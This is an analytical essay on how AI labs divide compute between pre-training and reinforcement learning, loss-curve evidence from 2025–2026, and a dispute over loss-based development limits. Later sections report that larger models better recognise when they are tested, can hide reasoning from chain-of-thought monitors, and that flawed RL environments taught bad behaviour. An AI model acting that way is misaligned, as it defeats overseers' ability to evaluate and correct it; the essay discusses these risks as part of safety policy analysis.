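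How much of Anthropic's recent progress to credit to RL depends partly on when that progress sped up, which is disputed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024, around the time labs turned to reasoning models. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in late 2026, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that this speed-up happened only at OpenAI. Anthropic's progress also became about twice as fast, but not until late 2025.

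Many people attribute Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents that help write code and run experiments. nostalgebraist suspects it is the same gain from large-scale RL, arriving about a year later. If AI assistance had caused a further acceleration, the writer argues, the frontier should now be moving about four times as fast as the original trend, and it isn't.

The loss curve partly supports this reading. Anthropic's loss was falling only slightly faster after February 2025 than before, so most of a twofold speed-up in the index must have another source, most likely RL. Pre-training also contributed, since the loss fell by 0.029 between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mythos Preview.

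METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal evidence to examine how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, but it did not settle the question. According to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### RL shares at other developers

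Only a few developers have given figures for the compute they use for RL, and those figures measure different things. Some cover all post-training, which puts an upper limit on the RL share. Other available figures come from outside analysts.

| Model | Compute after pre-training, relative to pre-training | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI, 2024) | about 1% | Ord's illustration |
| o3 (OpenAI, 2025) | about 10% | Ord's illustration |
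| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google, 2025) | probably under 5% | Kourabi and Patel's estimate |
| Qwen models (Alibaba, as of January 2026) | about 5% | Kourabi and Patel's estimate |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | more than 10% | DeepSeek's technical report |
| Grok 4 (xAI, 2025) | about 100% | xAI's launch presentation |
| Composer 1.5 (Cursor, 2026) | more than 100% | Cursor's announcement |

The shares in the table range from under 5% to more than half of the total within about a year, though labs with the same a and b should all converge on the same share. With a = 2 and b = 1, a lab at 5% needs about 49% more compute to match the results of the best split, while a lab at 50% needs only 6% more. If those values are roughly right, Google and the Qwen team were still at the start of the catch-up phase, and xAI had finished it and gone slightly past the best split.

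Kourabi and Patel support part of this. They describe most Chinese labs as early in scaling RL, held back by a shortage of good tasks and compute. Google had increased post-training for Gemini 3, but they thought the amount was still small compared with other labs'. Google was also among the labs that gained most from pre-training, so its *a* may have been higher than OpenAI's, or its RL recipe may have been less developed.

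Cursor's figure has a different explanation. The company makes a coding tool, so it needs a model that is good at one kind of work. RL is better at improving performance on tasks the model's developer chooses than at raising general ability, so b should be larger for a specialised coding model than for a general-purpose chatbot.

Microsoft AI trained its base model on about 8,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips and followed the main run with 3.55 trillion tokens of mid-training, about 12% as many as in the main run. Counting mid-training as preparation for RL would give a noticeably higher RL share than counting it as pre-training.

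### Faster progress in loss without faster progress in capability

OpenAI's loss fell faster during 2026, but it is hard to find the clear rise in capability that this should have produced. METR estimated that the loss had been falling 4 to 10 times as fast since early 2026, according to 机器之心's summary, but saw no comparable acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index.

In Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models, the index rose by 22 points in the 11 months from GPT-4o to o3, or about 24 points a year. It rose by 27.4 points in the 19 months from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, or about 17 points a year. The second period includes several months of 2025 before the loss began to fall quickly, so the lower rate doesn't rule out a recent acceleration, but a sevenfold one would be hard to miss.

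The gain is also smaller than one would expect from earlier models. GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and scored 10 points higher. At that rate, the fall of 0.141 from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra would add 50 points without any contribution from RL. The actual gain from both methods together was 27.4 points. The gap has several possible explanations.

The index may understate recent progress, because benchmarks stop distinguishing between models once most models do well on them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published by METR, that models' ability to do AI research is also getting harder to measure. Pachocki reports that OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year, and that groundbreaking results began with a model whose loss was about 0.76. An index built from benchmarks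 with known answers would hardly reflect such a change. Mowshowitz accepts this account but questions whether the lower loss caused the mathematical gains, since everything about the models was improving over the same months.

RL's contribution may also have shrunk while pre-training's grew. The basic formula predicts this once the one-off gain from correcting the split runs out. A lab then needs better pre-training to keep the same pace, and the index would rise steadily even though the source of its growth had changed. Testing this would require OpenAI to publish its RL compute.

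The loss on OpenAI's own code may also have fallen faster than the loss on other text. A model trained on more or better code will predict OpenAI's codebase more accurately, without an equal improvement in general ability. Pachocki acknowledges a similar problem with the older models on the chart, writing that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 given their training data. He says he chose code because OpenAI relies on it most today.

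Kaplan concludes more generally that loss can't serve as a proxy for a finished model's ability, so he argues against relying on loss alone to limit development.

### How far to trust the loss figures

These figures are least reliable for comparing companies, because each lab tests on different text and may split text into tokens differently. If two models predict a passage equally well overall but one model's tokenizer produces 10% fewer tokens, that model's average error per token is about 11% higher, because the same total error is spread over fewer tokens.

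OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could also affect comparisons within its own series. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures may not correct for the change. If they don't, and the new tokenizer produces fewer tokens on OpenAI's code, GPT-4o's loss is too high relative to GPT-4's, and the flat stretch of the curve understates progress.

The change of tokenizer can't explain the steep fall in 2026. Microsoft AI reported that its MAI-2 Base model has a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's test text, about the same as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the two models use the same tokenizer. MAI-Thinking-1 used the tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o, so OpenAI has apparently kept it since 2024. Microsoft AI's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested that labs with different tokenizers report loss per byte of text rather than per token, since the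 byte count doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz, who reports the worry, doubts it but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. Microsoft's result is some evidence against the worry. Microsoft trained its own model and reached a loss well below GPT-4.5's on the same text, which makes it less likely that OpenAI's own low figures come from its code leaking into its training data. However, one model is little evidence on whether the pace in 2026 was seven times the earlier one or only three.

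Some training choices can also raise the loss without making the model worse after RL. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's examples include how quickly updates shrink at the end of training, additional training objectives, and objectives other than next-token prediction.

The lowest achievable loss is also unknown. OpenAI expects loss to fall more slowly as models approach that floor, with each small reduction corresponding to a larger gain in ability. If so, equal reductions in loss at different points on the curve correspond to different gains in ability, and a straight line fitted through them is less informative than it appears.

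RL compute remains the largest gap in the evidence. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three measures that would help the public follow AI development, and includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures. Even with full disclosure, RL compute would be hard to define. Pachocki notes that new methods can blur the line between training phases, and Kaplan warns that a lab could move ordinary next-token prediction into its RL stage. That would raise the RL share without any real change in how the lab trains its model.

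### More compute or better methods

The fall in loss during 2026 does not show that labs gave pre-training much more compute. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, ten times the compute lowered the loss by 0.034. Even if every tenfold increase lowered it by that much, getting from GPT-4's 0.91 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 would take more than four of them, or over 20,000 times GPT-4's compute. Labs have not come close to using that much, so most of the improvement must have come from better data, model designs and training methods.

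OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to "long term research and compute investments" and less to AI automating the work, though it reports that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. Those investments include experiments, so this explanation doesn't conflict with the calculation.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train, in some cases far less. According to IT之家, he also said that much of the recent gain came from better algorithms and that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. Anthropic had earlier said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and cost a few tens of millions of dollars, according to an article correction quoted in Willison (2025).

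A training run of 10²⁶ FLOPs takes about 69 million chip-hours at 40% of an H100's top speed, which would cost $100 million to $210 million at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. That is about 2% to 4% of the at least $5.93 billion that Anthropic spent on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. A run with a lot of RL would cost more because rollouts use chips less efficiently. Even so, Anthropic could afford several runs of that size, or a much larger one.

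The record departs most from the basic formula in the size of the final run. The formula assumes that a lab has a fixed budget for that run and spends all of it. Anthropic appears to choose the size of the run and keep it small, because experiments are worth more and larger models are expensive to serve. Kaplan says that total training compute has become a much poorer guide to capability than loss. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOPs in one run, while still needing enormous amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and RL.

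Efficiency gains also make it harder to infer from a lab's results how it divided compute between the two methods, because in the basic formula these gains don't change the best shares. A lab that cut its loss steeply in 2026 could have raised, lowered or kept its RL share.

Both methods are therefore improving together, which was not true at OpenAI from 2023 to late 2025. It is less certain that they are receiving compute in steady proportions, as the basic formula recommends once the catch-up is over. The best evidence for this is indirect. Anthropic's 2026 releases gained alternately from better base models and from post-training, and OpenAI returned to improving its base models after about 18 months of relying on RL, roughly when RL had stopped requiring much less compute than pre-training.

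## What the allocation models predict about lab strategy

A lab can use the basic formula, in which capability is a ln P + b ln R, to decide how to divide its compute. If labs roughly follow the formula, it also predicts what they will do when a new training method appears, a rival is ahead, or a rule limits one method. Several forecasters have published dated predictions on these questions, which can be tested against the events of 2025 and 2026.

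### RL grows fast, then keeps pace with total compute

If a lab has 100 units of pre-training compute and 1 unit of RL compute, with a = 2 and b = 1 as before, it should put all new compute into RL until RL reaches 50 units. If RL compute grows tenfold every four months, the rate Epoch AI cites for post-training compute, this catch-up takes about seven months. Afterwards, RL compute can grow only as fast as total compute. The table assumes that total compute triples each year outside the catch-up.

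| Phase | Growth of RL compute per year | Capability gained per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | none | 2.2 points |
| Catch-up | 1,000-fold | 6.9 points |
| After the catch-up | threefold | 3.3 points |

RL's growth should slow abruptly. Capability growth should be fast for a while and then settle at about one and a half times its old pace.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the start of this process. He wrote that labs mainly scaled up pre-training from 2020 to 2023, and that RL became a second thing to scale in 2024. He added that every company was still spending little on RL, and that going from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains. The formula gives a similar result. If a lab has spent $30 million on pre-training, another $0.9 million there adds 0.06 points, while raising RL spending from $0.1 million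 to $1 million adds 2.3.

Amodei said companies were working to raise RL spending to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. xAI probably reached hundreds of millions within six months, since Grok 4 used about as much compute for RL as for pre-training and Epoch AI estimates that it cost around $500 million to train. It is unclear whether any lab has spent billions on RL for one model. Using 10²⁶ FLOPs for RL would cost between $200 million and $1.7 billion at the chip speeds and prices that Denain and Wu assumed, and most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ FLOPs in total.

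Epoch AI forecast in May 2025 that compute for reasoning training would converge with the overall frontier by 2026. In September it predicted that the fast growth would last little more than another year. The forecast was right for the fastest labs, since Grok 4 had already reached parity in July 2025. It was too early for others if, as Kourabi and Patel wrote in January 2026, Alibaba's Qwen models used only about 5% as much compute after pre-training as during it.

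The prediction about capability was less accurate, because the speed-up happened but the later slowdown did not. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index has risen in a straight line since the first reasoning models, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. On the slightly different version of the index that Kaplan used, the best score rose about 19 points a year between o3 in April 2025 and Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

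One likely reason for the missing slowdown is that the frontier combines several labs, which went through the catch-up at different times. OpenAI began in 2024, and nostalgebraist dates Anthropic's speed-up to late 2025. Another likely reason is that pre-training improved faster in 2026. Steady efficiency gains wouldn't explain the missing slowdown, because they would have raised the pace both before and after the catch-up.

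### Pre-training resumes after the catch-up

Once RL has half as much compute as pre-training, two of every three new units should go to pre-training. A lab usually has to train a new base model to use more pre-training compute, so its pre-training compute rises in a jump. If a lab has used 100 units for pre-training and 1 for RL, training a new base model beats further RL on the old one only when the lab has about 260 new units. If the compute available for one release starts at 101 units, it reaches that level in 16 months if it doubles every year, or 10 months if it triples.

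OpenAI announced its first reasoning model in September 2024, and METR dates the acceleration in the company's pre-training loss to February 2026, 17 months later. This timing is close to the model's prediction, but the match overstates how well the model explains OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI trained a larger base model for GPT-4.5 in between, and Kourabi and Patel say it also had pre-training problems to fix.

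During the gap, many observers concluded that scaling up pre-training had stopped working. Former OpenAI research chief Bob McGrew disagreed, according to Transformer, which attributed the pause to two temporary conditions, a shortage of chips and the discovery of a more efficient way to turn compute into performance. The formula supports the second explanation, since a lab would neglect pre-training during the catch-up even if the returns to pre-training hadn't changed.

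Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It expected training compute to start growing again because the easy gains from RL would soon run out and OpenAI was adding many more chips. Its reasons for doubt included shortages of good text and RL tasks, and the difficulty of defining training compute.

Transformer reported that Epoch's researchers also expected pre-training compute to exceed the amount used for GPT-4.5. Josh You doubted that it could return to growing a hundredfold every two years, because a lab would need ten times as many chips each year. He thought a hundredfold increase every three years might be feasible, but that would still require fivefold growth each year.

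OpenAI's falling loss shows that pre-training resumed as a source of progress. It is harder to tell whether the GPT-6 models used more compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI published the losses but not the compute. OpenAI attributes the falling loss to long-term investment in research and compute, which is consistent with the forecast but doesn't confirm it.

Anthropic, by contrast, trained most of its 2026 Claude models with under 10²⁶ FLOPs, less than half of the roughly 2.5 × 10²⁶ that GPT-4.5 took. The GPT-4.5 figure is ten times an estimate for GPT-4. Transformer cites leaked data that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, which comes to roughly 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs at 40% of top speed. Outsiders had assumed that Anthropic's runs were far larger, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026).

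Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, shows how hard it is to tell whether a model improved because of larger training runs or better methods. Anthropic credited the model's jump in ability to human research and withheld the details. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* called more training compute another likely factor and repeated researcher Ryan Greenblatt's speculation that Anthropic had scaled up or improved pre-training. The loss curve Kaplan later published confirms that the base model improved but can't show how much of the improvement came from compute.

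Amodei predicted in 2025 that labs would put every efficiency gain into smarter models and keep spending more. This holds for Anthropic's total spending but not for its final training runs, which the company seems to have kept small.

### Labs behind the frontier

A lab that can copy other labs' improvements should spend a smaller share of its compute on experiments. Under the earlier calculation, a lab whose experiments triple its efficiency, with five yearly models benefiting, should put about 21% of its research and training compute into final runs. If a follower copies most of that improvement from the leaders, and its own experiments add only a factor of 1.2, it should put 61% into final runs.

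ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives evidence that follower labs benefit a great deal from leading ones. The article calls this "drafting", after cyclists who ride behind a leader to save energy. Chinese labs can use efficiency gains that American labs have proven, train on the same RL environments more cheaply, and distil American models. The article estimates that Chinese labs are 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting.

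Amodei expected the barrier to rise. In January 2025 he wrote that several companies could make good reasoning models, but only while RL was still cheap and only if they had a strong base model. He judged DeepSeek's V3 to be close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older. Based on ChinaTalk's figure, the gap does not seem to have widened since, even though the leaders have spent far more. The two estimates use different methods, so the comparison is rough.

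Whether followers actually spend less on experiments is unclear. Denain and Wu's comparison of OpenAI with two Chinese companies was inconclusive, and DeepSeek looks like a counterexample. Amodei cites reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia chips worth about $1 billion, while DeepSeek reported in its paper that training V3 cost $6 million. If the chips last four years, that run cost about 2% of one year's chip spending. Amodei believes the rest of the chips went to developing the ideas behind V3 and to larger models that weren't ready. DeepSeek may have copied less than the prediction assumes, or may have needed many experiments to adapt to its chips.

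Followers can also save compute by starting from someone else's base model. With 50 units, a lab should spend 33 on pre-training and 17 on RL, which gives 9.8 points. If it instead starts from a base model that had 100 units of pre-training and spends all 50 of its own on RL, it gets 13.1 points, as much as a lab with 150 units. A weaker base model is still worth using if it had at least about 58% of the 33 units the lab would otherwise spend on pre-training.

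*CantoneseLLM v2* follows this approach, which is common among small developers. Wealthier followers often pre-train their own base models, as Microsoft AI and DeepSeek did. The formula includes only compute, so it leaves out other reasons to own a base model, such as control over its size, training text and licence. Control over the text is especially valuable, given the evidence that relevant pre-training text raises the return to RL.

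### Specialisation

RL gives labs a reason to specialise if what a model learns from one kind of task doesn't help with others. Suppose one lab splits 50 units of RL compute evenly between coding and mathematics, while a rival puts all 50 into coding. The rival is 0.69 points ahead in coding, and the first lab would need 41% more pre-training compute to close the gap. Specialising is the better strategy if customers choose the best model for each kind of work. If they want one model for everything, the specialist loses more from its weakness in mathematics than it gains from its lead in coding.

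Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compared Claude models' scores in each subject with their general scores. In most generations, Claude has been stronger at software engineering than its general score suggests, and weaker at mathematics. These scores are relative to other language models, so they show where Claude leads its rivals. Cursor's RL-heavy coding model is a clearer case of specialization.

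The evidence for RL as the cause is weaker. Amodei described Claude as extremely good at coding in January 2025, when by his account RL spending was small everywhere. Much of the early difference must therefore have come from something else, perhaps the pre-training text or the fine-tuning examples. The gap in mathematics may also be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 scored within one point of their general level in it, closer than earlier models did.

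Labs can also specialise internally and still sell a general model, as DeepSeek did when it merged its experts into one. This uses more compute than training one specialist, but it keeps customers who want one product. As RL budgets grow, large labs can train for more fields, so specialisation should be strongest among small companies and early in the catch-up.

### Limiting pre-training

Suppose a lab uses 100 units of compute for pre-training and 50 for RL, and its budget doubles to 300 units. Without a limit on pre-training, the lab should use 200 for pre-training and 100 for RL. If a rule holds pre-training at 100, the lab should put the other 200 into RL. It then gains 1.39 points instead of 2.08, so the rule removes a third of the gain from the larger budget. The share lost rises to about half at a budget of 1,500 and approaches two thirds as budgets grow further. If a better base model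 also makes RL more productive, as the chess experiment found, the rule removes about half of the gain even at 300.

The limit slows progress and changes where it comes from. It also halves the gain from one more unit of compute in the final run, from 0.010 to 0.005 points, which gives the lab a reason to move some compute to experiments or to serving customers.

Unlike a limit on compute, a limit on loss also blocks gains from better methods. Suppose the budget doubles while researchers make pre-training three times as efficient. The lab can then reach its old loss with only 33 units of compute.

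| Rule | Pre-training compute | RL compute | Capability gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 200 | 100 | 4.28 points |
| Pre-training compute no higher than before | 100 | 200 | 3.58 points |
| Loss no lower than before | 33 | 267 | 1.67 points |

The loss limit slows the lab much more and pushes much more compute into RL. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* includes a related point from Tenobrus, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Tenobrus argued that limits based on loss are a better idea than limits on compute alone because much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently.

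### The dispute over a loss limit

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed that developers commit not to cross shared limits, based on loss and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a person or program checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* noted that he set no first limit and no date.

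Pachocki argues for targeting pre-training because he thinks it creates new abilities that nobody can predict in advance, which RL and other techniques then draw out. He expects further transformative abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test text, though he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects models to become harder to audit and better at recognising tests. OpenAI's best internal model has a loss of 0.732, which is about two and a half to four months of progress from that range at the pace METR estimated for 2026.

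He is also worried about AI speeding up research on pre-training. OpenAI's models began solving open problems in mathematics so suddenly that he thinks a similar run of discoveries in training methods is conceivable as early as 2027. He doubts that progress in alignment and monitoring would keep up. The possibility of such discoveries is the strongest reason to limit loss instead of compute, since better methods would let a lab reach a lower loss without exceeding a compute limit.

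Kaplan agreed that labs should share such measures and avoid AI systems improving themselves without human oversight, but objected to basing a limit on loss. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he gave three reasons. Loss doesn't reflect the capability that RL adds, so a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, a more capable model. A lab could also evade the limit with almost no drawback by training in ways that raise the loss. And a limit on pre-training alone would lead companies to do more RL, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models pursuing goals their developers didn't intend.

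The formula supports Kaplan on the direction of the shift, since RL's share of compute rises from a third to two thirds or more. But the lab ends up less capable in every version of the example than it would have been without the limit, so the formula doesn't support a stronger conclusion that the limit would achieve nothing. Pachocki had also listed the failure to count advances outside pre-training as a weakness of his measure, and proposed combining the measure with others.

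The dispute then depends on whether RL is riskier than pre-training. Kaplan's evidence comes partly from inside Anthropic, which has thousands of RL environments and found signs that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. He also cites misalignment scores from automated tests, which IT之家 gives as 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. The scores fall as the base models get larger, but Kaplan warns that larger models are also better at noticing when someone is testing them, which complicates the comparison. The four models may also differ in their RL, so the scores can't isolate the effect of size.

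He also concedes that a stronger base model can do more of its reasoning internally, without writing it down for a monitor to read. Claude Mythos 5.1 also controls what it writes in its reasoning better than earlier models when asked to. Pre-training thus makes it harder to monitor a model's reasoning, while poor RL environments can teach bad behaviour directly. Both risks are real, but no published figure measures them on the same scale.

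In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) considered a simple loss limit under which labs train no model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They concluded that it would be good, though not as good as other ways to slow down, and that it could be part of a larger scheme. They consider loss harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because it is a concrete number. But they point out that a lab could probably build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, and that such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly.

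A limit also does not restrict experiments. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports Anthropic's concern that labs would use the waiting time to find better training methods. If efficiency keeps improving threefold a year during a six-month limit, a lab that then starts a new run has a recipe 1.7 times as efficient, which adds 1.65 points in the formula and makes up for part of the delay as soon as the limit ends.

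Kaplan prefers to measure the finished model, using a capability score after RL, tests of whether the model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Faisal reports that Kaplan also wants outside auditors inside the labs. A limit on finished capability wouldn't favour either training stage, because the lab would reach the limit with the least compute by keeping the usual split. The disadvantage is that a lab learns the final score only after it has built the model, whereas it can check loss during pre-training.

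### When safety sets the timing

Marginal returns don't explain several interruptions at the two leading labs in 2026. In August, OpenAI paused RL for two weeks on models it intended to deploy while it made its research environments more secure and extended its monitoring, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. It said the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

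On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pre-training its next flagship model at least six weeks late, in January 2027 instead of November. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that he attributed the delay to higher standards for safety and alignment, and said no incident had caused it. Dozens of engineers had moved from expanding the models' abilities to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were making the same move. Anthropic will extend the delay if its security work isn't good enough by January.

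Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model, during which it won't use the model to speed up further development. Amodei wants American law to require similar limits, including pauses of 60 to 90 days between model generations, according to InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude* (2026).

These pauses probably set the labs back by less time than they last. In the formula, losing two weeks of a six-month RL run subtracts 0.08 points, or about nine days of progress at the steady pace. A pre-training run that starts six weeks late can use newer methods and chips, which would make it about 18% more efficient, based on Epoch AI's estimates of their progress. Amodei says Anthropic's smaller research projects are continuing and will make up some, but by no means all, of the delay.

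A lab following the formula would give the idle pre-training chips to RL on its existing models. In its announcement, Anthropic mentions moving people and resources to safety but doesn't say how much of the freed compute went to RL. If most of it did, the delay would have an effect similar to a temporary limit on pre-training.

### Uncertainty, rivalry and different risks

The formula assumes that a lab knows a and b. If a lab knows that a = 2 but thinks b is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2, its best choice is to use the average, 1.25, and give RL 38% of its compute. If b turns out to be 0.5, the error is equivalent to losing 8% of the compute budget, and if b turns out to be 2, about 3%. Large experiments to measure b more precisely are therefore hardly worth the compute they use. Uncertainty about the shape of the curve is more serious. A lab that can't tell whether RL is about to level off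 may reasonably keep some compute in reserve.

A lab competing for customers cares about its lead as well as its own capability. With GPT-5, for example, pressure from competitors led OpenAI to release a smaller model sooner. According to thezvi, Amodei rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might reach powerful AI first, though he thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

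ChinaTalk argues that a slowdown would reduce the United States' lead less than many people expect. Each step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so a lab that gives up a large share of its compute loses a smaller share of its capability. In the formula, halving a budget lowers the result by 2.08 points, or about seven and a half months of growth if compute triples each year. Slower American releases would also leave Chinese labs fewer new models to learn from. According to the article, limits on compute or on automated research would still remove a good part of the lead.

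The formula also gives a point of capability the same weight whether it comes from pre-training or RL. A lab that wants to account for harm should subtract the expected harm from each method's marginal return before comparing the two. With a budget of 300, if each unit of RL carried an expected harm worth 0.005 points and pre-training carried none, the best amount of RL would fall from 100 units to about 73. If pre-training carried the harm instead, the best amount of RL would rise. Pachocki and Kaplan in effect disagree about which method's return should be reduced more.
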